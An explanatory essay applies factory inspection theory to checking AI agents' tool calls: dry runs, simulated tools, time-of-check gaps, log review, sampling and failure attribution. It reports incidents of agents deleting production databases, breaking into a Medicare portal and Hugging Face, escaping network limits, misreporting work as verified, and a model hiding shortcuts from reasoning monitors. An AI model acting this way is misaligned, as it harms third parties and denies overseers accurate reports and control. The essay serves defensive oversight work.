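Suppose a machinist tries a new cutting program on a block of wax, measures the result and finds a hole 2 mm out of place. Measuring a finished part and rejecting it is judgment inspection, but the wax part is not the product. Before any metal is cut, the trial has tested whether the program puts the holes in the right places, which is a condition for cutting the metal correctly.

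A dry run of a tool call is likewise judgment inspection of a stand-in for the result. Because the inspection happens before the real call, it also acts as source inspection of that call, provided that a failed inspection stops the call.

The trial can mislead the machinist in three ways. Wax is softer than metal, so the trial won't show whether the metal will snap the drill bit. The machinist may load the metal without measuring the wax, or somebody may change the bit between the trial and the real cut. Dry runs of software can fail in the same ways.

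A dry run can reveal problems that the designers of a precondition check didn't anticipate. If a preview lists 40,000 files for deletion when the user expected 40, the user can see that something is wrong, even if nobody wrote a rule about the number of files.

### How Terraform previews a change

Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and databases. Users describe the setup they want in text files, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the real objects it manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how the program prepares a preview:

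1. It reads the real objects listed in the state, to bring its information up to date.
2. It compares them with the text files and notes the differences.
3. It proposes the changes that would make the real objects match the files.

The `plan` command stops there, and a second command, `apply`, makes the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* gives three ways to run it, which treat the preview differently:

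- On its own, `apply` makes a new plan, shows it and waits for a person to approve it.
- With the option `-auto-approve`, it makes a new plan and carries it out without asking.
- If the user passes it a plan saved earlier, it carries out that plan without asking, because Terraform treats passing the file as approval.

Only the first way guarantees that Terraform waits for someone to approve or reject the plan. With automatic approval, Terraform calculates the same plan but applies it whether or not it is acceptable, so the preview isn't an inspection. The safety of a saved plan depends on the review it had before somebody passed it on. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* therefore puts a human review between saving a plan and applying it, and recommends automatic approval only for infrastructure that isn't critical.

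If a user turns off Terraform's prompts without supplying a saved plan or enabling automatic approval, `apply` treats the changes as unapproved and fails.

With one option, `plan` exits with code 0 if nothing would change, 1 if there was an error and 2 if there are changes to make. A harness could use code 2 to stop a task that should leave the infrastructure alone. But the code is the same for adding a label to a server and deleting a database, so if a task is supposed to change something, the plan itself has to be read more closely.

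### How much of the real path the trial follows

Terraform calculates its preview separately from the changes. Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines, sends a dry-run request through most of the path that a real one takes. According to its documentation, the server runs the programs that may alter or reject a request, fills in missing values, merges the change with the existing object and checks the result against the schema. It then returns the resulting object without storing it. If any of those programs would cause a side effect, the server rejects the dry run.

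Kubernetes' command-line program also offers a much weaker trial. *KEP-576* (2018), the feature's design document, explains that the client-side version only prints the object that the program would otherwise send to the server. The server-side trial returns an error if the user tries to create an object that already exists, but the client-side one can't detect this. Both use the flag `--dry-run`, so an approver who learns only that "the dry run passed" may not know which one ran.

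The server also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an engineer can't use Kubernetes' permissions to let an agent preview a change but not make it. The harness has to hold back the real call until a person or a program has accepted the preview.

A dry run can cover a whole sequence of actions. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025), an agent directs a simulated robot arm that moves blocks between stacks. One of the agent's tools takes a complete list of moves and checks each against the rules without moving anything. If any move is illegal, the tool reports the first one and explains the problem.

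The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 puzzles, once each. It solved 28 of the 40 that had a solution and recognised that the other ten had none. On the easiest puzzles it needed 1.1 attempts on average to produce a list of moves that passed the check, and 3.1 when it could see only the top two blocks of each stack. The researchers didn't run the agent without the checking tool, so the results don't show how much the tool helped. The tool checks only whether the moves are legal, so it passes a list of legal moves that builds the wrong stack.

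### When a model imagines the result

Most tools have no trial mode. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, replaced the tools with language models that invent their responses. An agent first practises a task in this simulation:

1. Fixed rules and a helper model check the name and arguments of each call.
2. A model writes a plausible response, using the tool's description and a running summary of what earlier calls did.
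3. A model updates the summary, for instance from three apples in a shopping cart to two.
4. When the agent has finished, a judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the summary.
5. If something is missing, the agent gets the reasons and starts again from the original state, up to three times. If nothing is missing, the successful plan goes into the prompt of an agent with the real tools.

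The team tested the method on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a set of 3,633 tasks that measure how well models use tools. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.9 to 84.6 percent, and the newer GPT-5.5's rose from 75.6 to 81.1 percent. On τ²-bench, which uses simulated customers, GPT-4o rose from 54.2 to 60.7 percent and GPT-5.5 from 85.5 to 87.9 percent.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the judge, which compared the simulation's outcome with the request. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, GPT-4o scored 61.0 percent alone and 72.0 percent with Gecko. Without the check on arguments, the score was 70.5 percent. When the team replaced the judge with a rule that accepted any attempt containing a tool call, the score fell to 61.5 percent.

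The judge made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o's solutions to tasks for which they already knew the right outcome. It wrongly rejected 3.3 percent of the good solutions when they had run on real tools and 8.7 percent when the tool responses were imagined. It accepted 12.5 percent of the failed solutions in both cases. On simple tasks, allowing up to three retries raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents.

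As the team used it, Gecko's simulation is informative inspection of the agent's drafts, with the advantage that faulty drafts do no damage. It isn't source inspection of the real calls, because a failed simulation doesn't stop them. If all the simulated attempts fail, the agent goes on to the real tools without a plan. If one succeeds, the agent gets the plan as guidance and can still depart from it. A harness could turn the simulation into source inspection by refusing to run the real task when every simulated attempt fails, though at these error rates it would also stop some good work.

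### When the stand-in differs from the real system

If an agent asks for a customer's bookings, then without the real data Gecko can only generate a plausible list, and a plan based on that list may fail on the real one. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the read-only tools, about half of the total, against the benchmark's actual databases, and simulated only the tools that change something. This gives the agent real facts to plan with and is still safe, because reading changes nothing.

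Zhang and colleagues also warn against simulating tools that depend on hidden expertise, exact running conditions or fast-changing data. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, warns that a confidently wrong simulation can be worse than none. An approver who has seen a successful simulation may check the real call less carefully, as pharmacy staff may have done after a single good scan.

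A dry run on the real server involves less guesswork, but it still has to stop before the final step. Kubernetes assigns some values, such as names, times and network addresses, only when it handles a request, so the values in a preview will probably differ from the real ones. An agent that copies an address from a preview into its next call may send that call to the wrong place.

The trial also omits whatever happens after storage. According to the documentation for Knative, an add-on for running applications on Kubernetes, a server-side dry run starts no part of the application and contacts no outside systems. An application that crashes as soon as it starts can therefore pass. To catch this, a team has to build a copy of the system and run the application there.

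Even an accurate preview may not expose an error. In the invented migration, a dry run through the wrong connection would list exactly the change the engineer expects, so it would reveal the mistake only if it also showed the database's name.

### When nobody reads the preview

In February 2026, an agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers, although Terraform produces a plan before it changes anything. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how it happened while he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, but he put them together to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The loss then took several steps:

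1. Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the infrastructure as nonexistent and planned to create everything again.
2. He let the agent run both `plan` and `apply`. He noticed the long list of new resources only as Terraform was creating them, and cancelled the run partway through.
3. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
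4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
5. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state, as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it. The command ran with automatic approval.

The database, the network and the servers disappeared, along with the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. They held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy in its own systems and restored it about 24 hours later.

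Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by the time of the deletion Terraform had a state file that accurately recorded the platform. HashiCorp's documentation describes `destroy` as a plan whose goal is to remove every object, so Terraform had to work out what it would delete before deleting it. The list of deletions would have included the production database, and a person who read it would very likely have stopped the command.

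Grigorev reaches the same view. He blames himself for delegating the commands to the agent, which removed the last safety layer. The agent now runs no Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and carries out the destructive actions himself. Rejection rates in Claude Code suggest that people review plans more carefully than single commands, so reviewing plans is a reasonable use of one person's attention.

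He also made changes that don't depend on attention. He moved the state file to shared storage, so Terraform can't start on a new computer without it. This fixes the condition that caused the duplicates, which is what vertical source inspection targets. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which blocks deletions until somebody turns it off. Every night, a program tests the recovery by building a new database from the latest backup and running a simple query on it.

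Some software requires a person to judge the plan. In HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform, a finished plan waits until an authorised person applies or discards it, and no other run can start in that workspace meanwhile. Users can switch this off with a setting that automatically applies any plan produced without errors, even one that would delete the production database.

### When the world changes after the preview

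A preview describes the system at one moment, and the longer a person takes to read it, the more time the system has to change. HashiCorp warns that changes made after a preview can alter the effect of a configuration. In the hosted version of Terraform, a team may preview a change from the command line and later start a separate run to apply it. If the infrastructure has changed in between, Terraform may make changes that nobody reviewed.

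Saved plans offer some protection. In a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, another user explains that Terraform numbers each new version of its state and writes the current number into the plan. If the number has changed when somebody applies the plan, Terraform rejects it. Applying one plan therefore invalidates any others based on the same state, so HashiCorp advises teams to deal with one plan at a time.

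The number belongs to Terraform's own record. If someone manually changes a server outside Terraform, the record stays the same and the old plan still passes. HashiCorp advises teams to prevent such changes, but they have to enforce this by other means.

Programmers call this problem time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. It also arises when an agent reads something and then acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measures it with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. In 56 of them, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

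They tried three countermeasures:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and the harness stops the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14 percent of those that the agent produced.
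- **Fusing the tools.** The harness replaces a risky pair with one tool that does both jobs. In the chat software, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer has to think in between.

With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. If those are shares of all 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks, which is weak evidence that the frequency fell. The evidence for the shorter gap is stronger. A vulnerable run is one in which a change could have mattered, so these figures don't measure actual harm.

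A longer gap leaves more time for a record to change. If other people change it at random about once an hour, the chance of a change during a gap of *t* hours is 1 − e⁻ᵗ. For 1.7 seconds that is about 1 in 2,100, and for 0.07 seconds about 1 in 51,000. If an engineer spends 20 minutes reviewing the preview, the chance is 28 percent. Careful review makes the first two failures of a dry run less likely, but it makes this one more likely because it lengthens the gap. A shorter gap helps less than these figures suggest against an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

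Browser agents have the same problem, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found two on stale checks. One is by Lilienthal and Hong, and the other demonstrated the problem in ten open-source browser agents. Rashidi considers stale checks one case of a broader fault, in which software checks an authorisation once and relies on it forever.

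### Joining the check to the action

Fusing two tools shortens the gap but leaves 0.07 seconds in which something can change. Closing it takes a conditional write, which makes the check and the change in one operation, like the database command that Zheng and colleagues tested. In Kubernetes it works as follows:

1. The agent reads an object, and the server includes the object's version number.
2. The agent prepares the change, and a person or program reviews the preview.
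3. The agent sends the real change together with the version number from the first step.
4. The server compares that number with the object's current version. If they match, it stores the change. If they differ, it refuses with a "409 Conflict" error, and the agent has to read the object again and prepare a new preview.

Ordinary web services can do the same. Akamai's documentation, *Concurrency control*, describes a server that sends a tag with each record. The client can return the tag with its change, and the server accepts the change only if the record still matches the tag. Like the General Motors welder, these servers leave no interval between checking the condition and acting on it.

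The condition lets the write succeed only if the object is still in the state the preview described. An engineer can therefore take 20 minutes to review a preview without risking a silent overwrite. If somebody changes the object in that time, which has a 28 percent chance of happening, the server will refuse the write and the engineer will have to look again.

This can be a nuisance when a record changes often, because the server rejects the request after any change, even one that doesn't affect the agent's action. Kubernetes also accepts requests that specify which conditions to test, so an agent could require only that a particular field still has the value that mattered. This causes fewer false alarms, but somebody has to choose the right field.

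A version number only detects changes to its own object. If a manager withdraws permission for a refund in one system while the agent updates the order in another, the withdrawal doesn't change the order's version, so the write goes through. The command in Zheng and colleagues' test could check the permission because it had access to both facts at once.

The protection is also sometimes optional. Akamai's clients may leave the tag out, and Kubernetes lets a client send a partial change without a version number. An agent might omit the number too, so the harness should add it or refuse a write without one. Some actions, such as sending an email, accept no condition. For those, the harness can only repeat the check immediately before the call to keep the gap short.

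## What kind of inspection is log review, and what can it still prevent?

Once an agent has sent an email, no later check can stop it. Log review, reading the record of an agent's past actions to find what went wrong, is usually the last check of all. It is judgment inspection if the reader only counts failures or sorts runs into good and bad, as in a monthly report of twelve wrong refunds, up from nine. If someone traces the twelve refunds to an out-of-date price list and replaces the list, the review becomes informative inspection because it has changed the process.

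The table puts the checks that follow an action in order of delay.

| Check | Typical delay | Kind | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads back its result | Seconds | Self-check | Later steps that build on the defect |
| The next step or a second agent tests the result | Seconds to minutes | Successive check | The same, including errors the first agent can't see |
| Tests at the end of the task | Minutes to hours | Informative if the reasons go back to the agent, judgment if the tests only reject | Delivery of the work, if it is still in a buffer |
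| Log review | Hours to weeks | Informative if a finding changes the process, otherwise judgment | Repeats in later tasks, and harm that builds up slowly |

### Reading back the result

An agent has good reason to check what it has just done, because a tool can report success when it has failed. Whether the check helps depends on whether the agent expects the tool to be wrong. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned wrong answers, such as 21, 205 or −25 when the correct answer was 25.

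When the calculator gave a wrong answer, the models tended to copy it and invent a justification. Their accuracy was up to 47 percent lower than without a calculator. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did notice when the calculator flipped the sign of the answer, which is the easiest of these faults to see.

When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy on these problems from 46 to 81 percent. A checklist of features to check, such as the sign and the last digit, worked about as well. The checklist gives the model something definite to look for, as Shingo's dish does for the worker. GPT-4 gained less, because it already got 86 percent right without a warning.

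These models are old, and current ones would do better at the arithmetic. But the experiment depended on the models being able to work out the right answer without the tool, which many agents can't do. An agent can redo a sum, but to check a file it has overwritten, it needs a reference from before the action or from another source. In the invented migration, looking for the deleted column through the same wrong connection would not reveal the mistake. If the harness queries staging through its own fixed connection, it finds the column still there and can alert the team within seconds. Production has already lost the column, but the team can start restoring it before many more orders fail.

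*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that never made such a check. The agent was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent twice saw output that showed the mistake, but the run ended with none of the work done and the account still under the wrong name.

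### When a second agent tests the work

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

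The agent at fault or its coordinator flagged a problem in 17 of the 95 runs, and another agent did so in only 3. Unlike the workers on Baudin's assembly lines, the agents mostly accepted what the previous agent gave them, so the handover was not really a check.

Some of the findings show less than they seem to. The researchers report that no response to an error completely removed its effects, but they studied only failed runs, and in each they recorded an error that had contributed to the failure. If an agent had caught and fully repaired the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study therefore can't show how often successive checks work. A language model, Claude, also did the labelling. In 88 of the runs, the researchers could compare the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step people had marked as decisive. The two were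 within one step of each other in 59 percent of those runs. The researchers report no human check of Claude's other labels.

In a typical failed response, the coordinating agent noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. In Shingo's terms, the feedback changed the operation but did not correct the cause, which it has to do to prevent the error from recurring.

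The researchers judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. They based this figure on the records and didn't rerun any task with such a reviewer, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### Tests at the end of a task

A final test can catch everything it was written to find and still come late. In the runs that Wang and colleagues took from one collection, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67 percent of the run. Most of the work in between depended on the error.

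That delay did little harm in these runs, because in 92 of the 95 no action touched a system that anyone else used. The agents were answering questions and writing programs in isolation, so a run that failed its final test wasted some computing time. If the intermediate steps had been payments or messages to customers, the same test would have found several defects after they had already left the company.

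A final test is informative inspection only if its result helps the agent on the next attempt, and a bare "wrong answer" helps very little.

### How many errors a sample lets through

People can't read everything an agent does, so log reviewers often read a sample. Suppose a reviewer reads a random fraction *s* of all actions and recognises every error among them. The chance that the first error found is the *k*th one the agent made is

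(1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹ *s*,

and the average value of *k* is 1/*s*. With a 5 percent sample, the agent therefore makes about 20 errors up to and including the first one that the reviewer finds. With a 1 percent sample, it makes about 100.

The number of errors that occur before one is caught varies widely around this average. A 5 percent sample has a 36 percent chance of catching none of the first 20 errors, and its chance of catching at least one reaches 95 percent only after 59. If the reviewer misses a fraction *m* of the errors in the sample, the average rises to 1/(*s*(1 − *m*)), so a reviewer who recognises only half of them finds the first one after about 40 errors on average.

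Delay adds to this number. If the agent makes *r* errors a day and the reviewer reads each action *d* days after it happened, the average number of errors before anyone can change the process is about

1/*s* + *rd*.

For an agent that makes two errors a day, the formula gives:

| Share of actions read | Delay | Errors before anyone can change the process |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1 |
| 5% | None | 20 |
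| All | One week | 15 |
| 5% | One week | 34 |

Reading the whole log a week late is only slightly better here than reading a twentieth of it immediately. A team with limited time may gain more from reviewing sooner than from reviewing a larger sample, and the advantage of reviewing sooner grows with the number of errors per day.

The calculation applies to recurring errors. If the agent takes a single disastrous action, a 5 percent sample has only a 5 percent chance of including it.

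### A finding that arrives late

Sampling wasn't the main problem in the breach of an Australian government website in June 2026, because the company responsible eventually searched its records very widely. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released by the Australian parliament:

1. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data.
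2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
3. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
4. On 11 September, the agency's staff found the email in a daily sweep of that inbox, and on 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability.
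5. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The government received its first notice 83 days after the breach. The search accounted for up to 54 of those days, and the other 29 passed after OpenAI had recorded what happened. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

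The review could not undo the intrusion, but it could prevent another one through the same flaw. According to OpenAI's email, the portal would carry out instructions that anyone sent through its public interface, with no password. The agency's staff couldn't fix the flaw until they knew about it, so other intruders could have used it at any time between the breach and the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent saw patients' records or deleted any data.

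Searching everything is expensive, even for a company as large as OpenAI. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's investigation into its agents' intrusions costs more than $500,000 a day and involves searching 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations as a result, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Even when a notice comes too late to prevent anything, it lets the people affected look for damage and repair it.

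Some damage can't be repaired by the time someone reviews the log. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. It removed another customer from the waiting list to get a place, and could not reverse the change. The gym could use the log to identify that customer, apologise and, if the class hadn't yet taken place, put them back on the list.

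### A finding that changes nothing

Detecting a problem quickly doesn't help if people decide to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Around late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

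The tool worked, and the people who followed up the alert found its source. In Shingo's terms, this was still judgment inspection, because the finding didn't change what the agents could do next. Grout and Downs raised the same objection to Shingo's claim of faster correction. A harness can suspend the agent when an alert arrives, without waiting for someone to decide to, and restart it only after somebody has dealt with the cause, but every false alarm then stops an evaluation.

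### Finding the faulty step in a long record

A reviewer who knows that a run failed still has to find where it went wrong before changing the process. A run may have hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it.

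Two benchmarks from 2025 started this line of work. TRAIL is a set of agent records in which people marked the errors. Who&When contains 184 failed runs. For each, a person named the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In tests on Who&When, models read the whole record at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it to narrow the search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the results "miserable" even for the leading models.

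Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GLM-5.2. Given the whole record at once, the model named the right agent in 62.5 percent of runs but the exact step in only 17.9 percent. Halving the record raised accuracy on the exact step to 31.5 percent.

Their own system, DeFA, reached 52.7 percent with the same model. It works by following how information moved through the run:

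1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used.
2. It marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect step got its information and what later steps did with the result.
4. It asks which single correction would have turned the failure into a success.

In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. Step 12 retrieved the right table. At step 16, an agent left out the film in tenth place and used the one below it, so step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count to step 16, the same step marked in the benchmark's human label. A reviewer who looked only at the final answer might have blamed step 19 and put a guard there instead of on step 16.

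Some systems score far higher on runs where researchers planted an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on the wording of labelled records. The model takes about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, so a company could apply it to the whole log instead of a sample. The table shows how often each method named the exact faulty step.

| Method | Natural failures | Planted errors |
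|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, whole record at once, as tested by Deng and colleagues | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2, by Deng and colleagues | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute, by Duan and colleagues | 27.1% and 37.5%, on two benchmarks | 90.9% |

The planted errors come from a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives a reliable label, but a planted error may look different from a natural one. Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the records, and their model still found 86.8 percent of the planted errors, which suggests it was partly recognising the form of the inserted text. Its accuracy fell to 49.0 percent on agent systems that weren't in its training data, about the same as always blaming the last step.

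Long, naturally occurring failures are the hardest. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reports 46.0 percent accuracy on the Who&When runs from automatically assembled teams of agents, but 29.1 percent on those from a hand-built system.

Some of the apparent errors may come from faulty labels. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records and found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs had crashed when a content filter blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. A reviewer who followed the labels would have tried to improve an agent instead of fixing the program around it.

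These tools can already reduce how much a reviewer has to read. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7 percent of the Who&When runs. RecordRoute's three most suspect steps included the labelled step in 77.8 percent of the natural failures in one benchmark. A reviewer still has to read those steps and decide which one was at fault.

### Turning a finding into a check before the action

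Once a reviewer knows the cause, the most useful thing to do with it is often to build a source inspection. For the invented migration, a team could proceed as follows:

1. It states the condition that was false, which is that the connection should have reached staging.
2. It finds a way for the harness to observe that condition, such as asking the live database for its name.
3. It makes the harness block the script whenever the name is wrong.
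4. It runs past actions from the log through the new check, to see how many bad ones it would have stopped and how many good ones it would have blocked.

The log helps with the last step by supplying real examples for estimating the miss rate and false-positive rate, provided it recorded the relevant condition at the time. A log that holds only the text of the commands wouldn't show which database each one reached.

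A July 2025 incident led to a similar change. An agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. An agent that makes the same error while developing an app now destroys only test data. This goes further than checking the connection before each command, because the wrong connection is no longer available. The change came after a customer had lost data, as Shingo's long route requires, but it protects other customers from the same kind of loss.

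OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes a comparable change. The company now trains and evaluates its most advanced models in offline environments, so an agent would have to escape before it could break into a website. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and they found ways out of the isolated machines and new paths to the internet. Because the test was designed to find such defects, OpenAI could learn from them before they affected anyone outside the company.

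Which check people choose depends on what they believe caused the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the intrusion at Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A stronger password would address the security issue but do little to stop models from using such strategies.

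### Systems that write their own guards

Some researchers have automated the route from a failure to a new guard. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, present a system that learns from each task an agent completes and applies the lessons only to later tasks. It does so at two speeds:

- After every task, it uses the record and a verdict on the outcome to update written rules, including what the agent may do and how the harness should respond to a warning.
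- Less often, it retrains a small model that judges whether a proposed action is safe. The training penalises missing an unsafe action more heavily than blocking a safe one.

The learning is informative inspection, and the rules and the retrained model then perform checks before later actions.

Cheng and colleagues ran an agent through 1,024 tasks from two safety benchmarks. Without a safeguard, 74.7 percent of the tasks ended in an unsafe outcome. A fixed version of the safeguard reduced this to 28.4 percent, and a version that learned reduced it to 14.0 percent. The agent also completed more tasks with the learning version (76.1 percent) than with the fixed one (43.8 percent), so learning didn't improve safety merely by blocking more work.

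Most of the gain came from updating the written rules, which alone brought unsafe outcomes down to 18.0 percent. That version reached 19.0 percent over the first 512 tasks, which implies about 17 percent over the second half. The early gain was large, but hundreds of further lessons reduced the rate only slightly, and it stayed far from zero. The benchmarks also supplied a verdict on every task, whereas an agent in a company would get one only if somebody noticed the harm. Many of the tasks were variations on the same situations, which makes past lessons easier to reuse.

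Better diagnosis makes this kind of feedback more useful. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's explanations of failed runs to Trace2Skill, a system that turns past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. DeFA gets the exact step wrong in nearly half of natural failures, so imperfect feedback can evidently help.

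### What the log leaves out

Every kind of log review depends on the record being complete. In an incident report, OpenAI described a gap in the logs that its business customers use to audit activity on their accounts. In November 2025, the company divided a large service into smaller ones and set up one of them incorrectly, so some events never reached the log. A separate fault had disrupted monitoring, and no alarm existed for a drop in the number of logged events. The company learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident in February 2026.

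A reviewer who reads a log with missing entries sees fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has improved. A harness can guard against this with a source inspection of its own, by writing each log entry before running the action and stopping the agent if the entry isn't safely stored.

Feedback can also damage the signal that reviewers depend on. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

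## How much checking should go before the action and how much after?

Shingo's argument leaves out the time and money spent on checks. Both were small in his case, because most of his devices were cheap to install and took almost no time to use. A check on an agent may use computing time, delay good work or take an engineer's attention. Deming worked out when inspection in a factory is worth its cost, and his rule needs only a few changes to fit tool calls.

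### Deming's rule

A factory that builds purchased parts into a larger product can inspect every part on arrival, or inspect none and repair the products that fail their final test. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compares the average cost per part of the two policies. The share of defective parts is *p*, inspecting one part costs *k*₁, repairing a product that failed because of a bad part costs *k*₂, and finding a good replacement part costs *k*.

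- Inspecting every part costs *k*₁ + *pk*.
- Inspecting none costs *p*(*k*₂ + *k*).

The replacement cost *pk* appears on both sides and cancels out, so inspecting everything is cheaper when *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and inspecting nothing is cheaper when *p* is smaller.

A card game in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) illustrates the rule. Players deal fifteen cards and treat clubs as defective, so *p* is one in four. If inspecting a card costs $1 and a repair costs $10, the break-even defect rate is 10 percent. Inspecting every card then costs $20 on average, compared with $42.50 for inspecting none. If inspection costs $2 and a repair costs $5, the break-even rate is 40 percent, and inspecting every card costs $40 on average, compared with $28.75 for inspecting none.

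Deming met a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, although only about 1.5 in 10,000 were bad. A test cost 30 cents and a repair $30, so testing would have paid only if at least 1 circuit in 100 had been bad. The unnecessary tests cost $17.76 per television, nearly a tenth of the cost of making it.

The answer is to inspect either every part or none, because in a stable process inspecting one part gives no information about the next, so the same calculation applies to each. Deming still wanted factories to look at some incoming parts, because they can't apply the rule without knowing the defect rate, *p*. Papadakis tried the rule on several manufacturing processes and reports that it matched good practice. In some of them, the defect rate never fell far enough for the factory to stop inspecting every part.

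An agent's error rate may change suddenly when a company switches to a new model or gives the agent a new kind of task. For such unpredictable cases Deming recommends rules by Joyce Orsini, which depend on how many times more a repair costs than an inspection:

- At 1,000 times or more, inspect everything.
- Below 10 times, inspect nothing.
- In between, inspect 200 items from each batch, and the rest of the batch if any of the 200 is bad.

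The middle rule could suit an agent that has prepared 5,000 changes to customer records in a buffer. It doesn't work for changes that go live one at a time, because there is no batch to hold back.

Downs and Grout modelled the costs of Shingo's methods and found that checking every unit is economical only if each check costs little relative to a repair or an ordinary inspection. They also found that managers can't always make self-checks as economical as a control chart based on samples.

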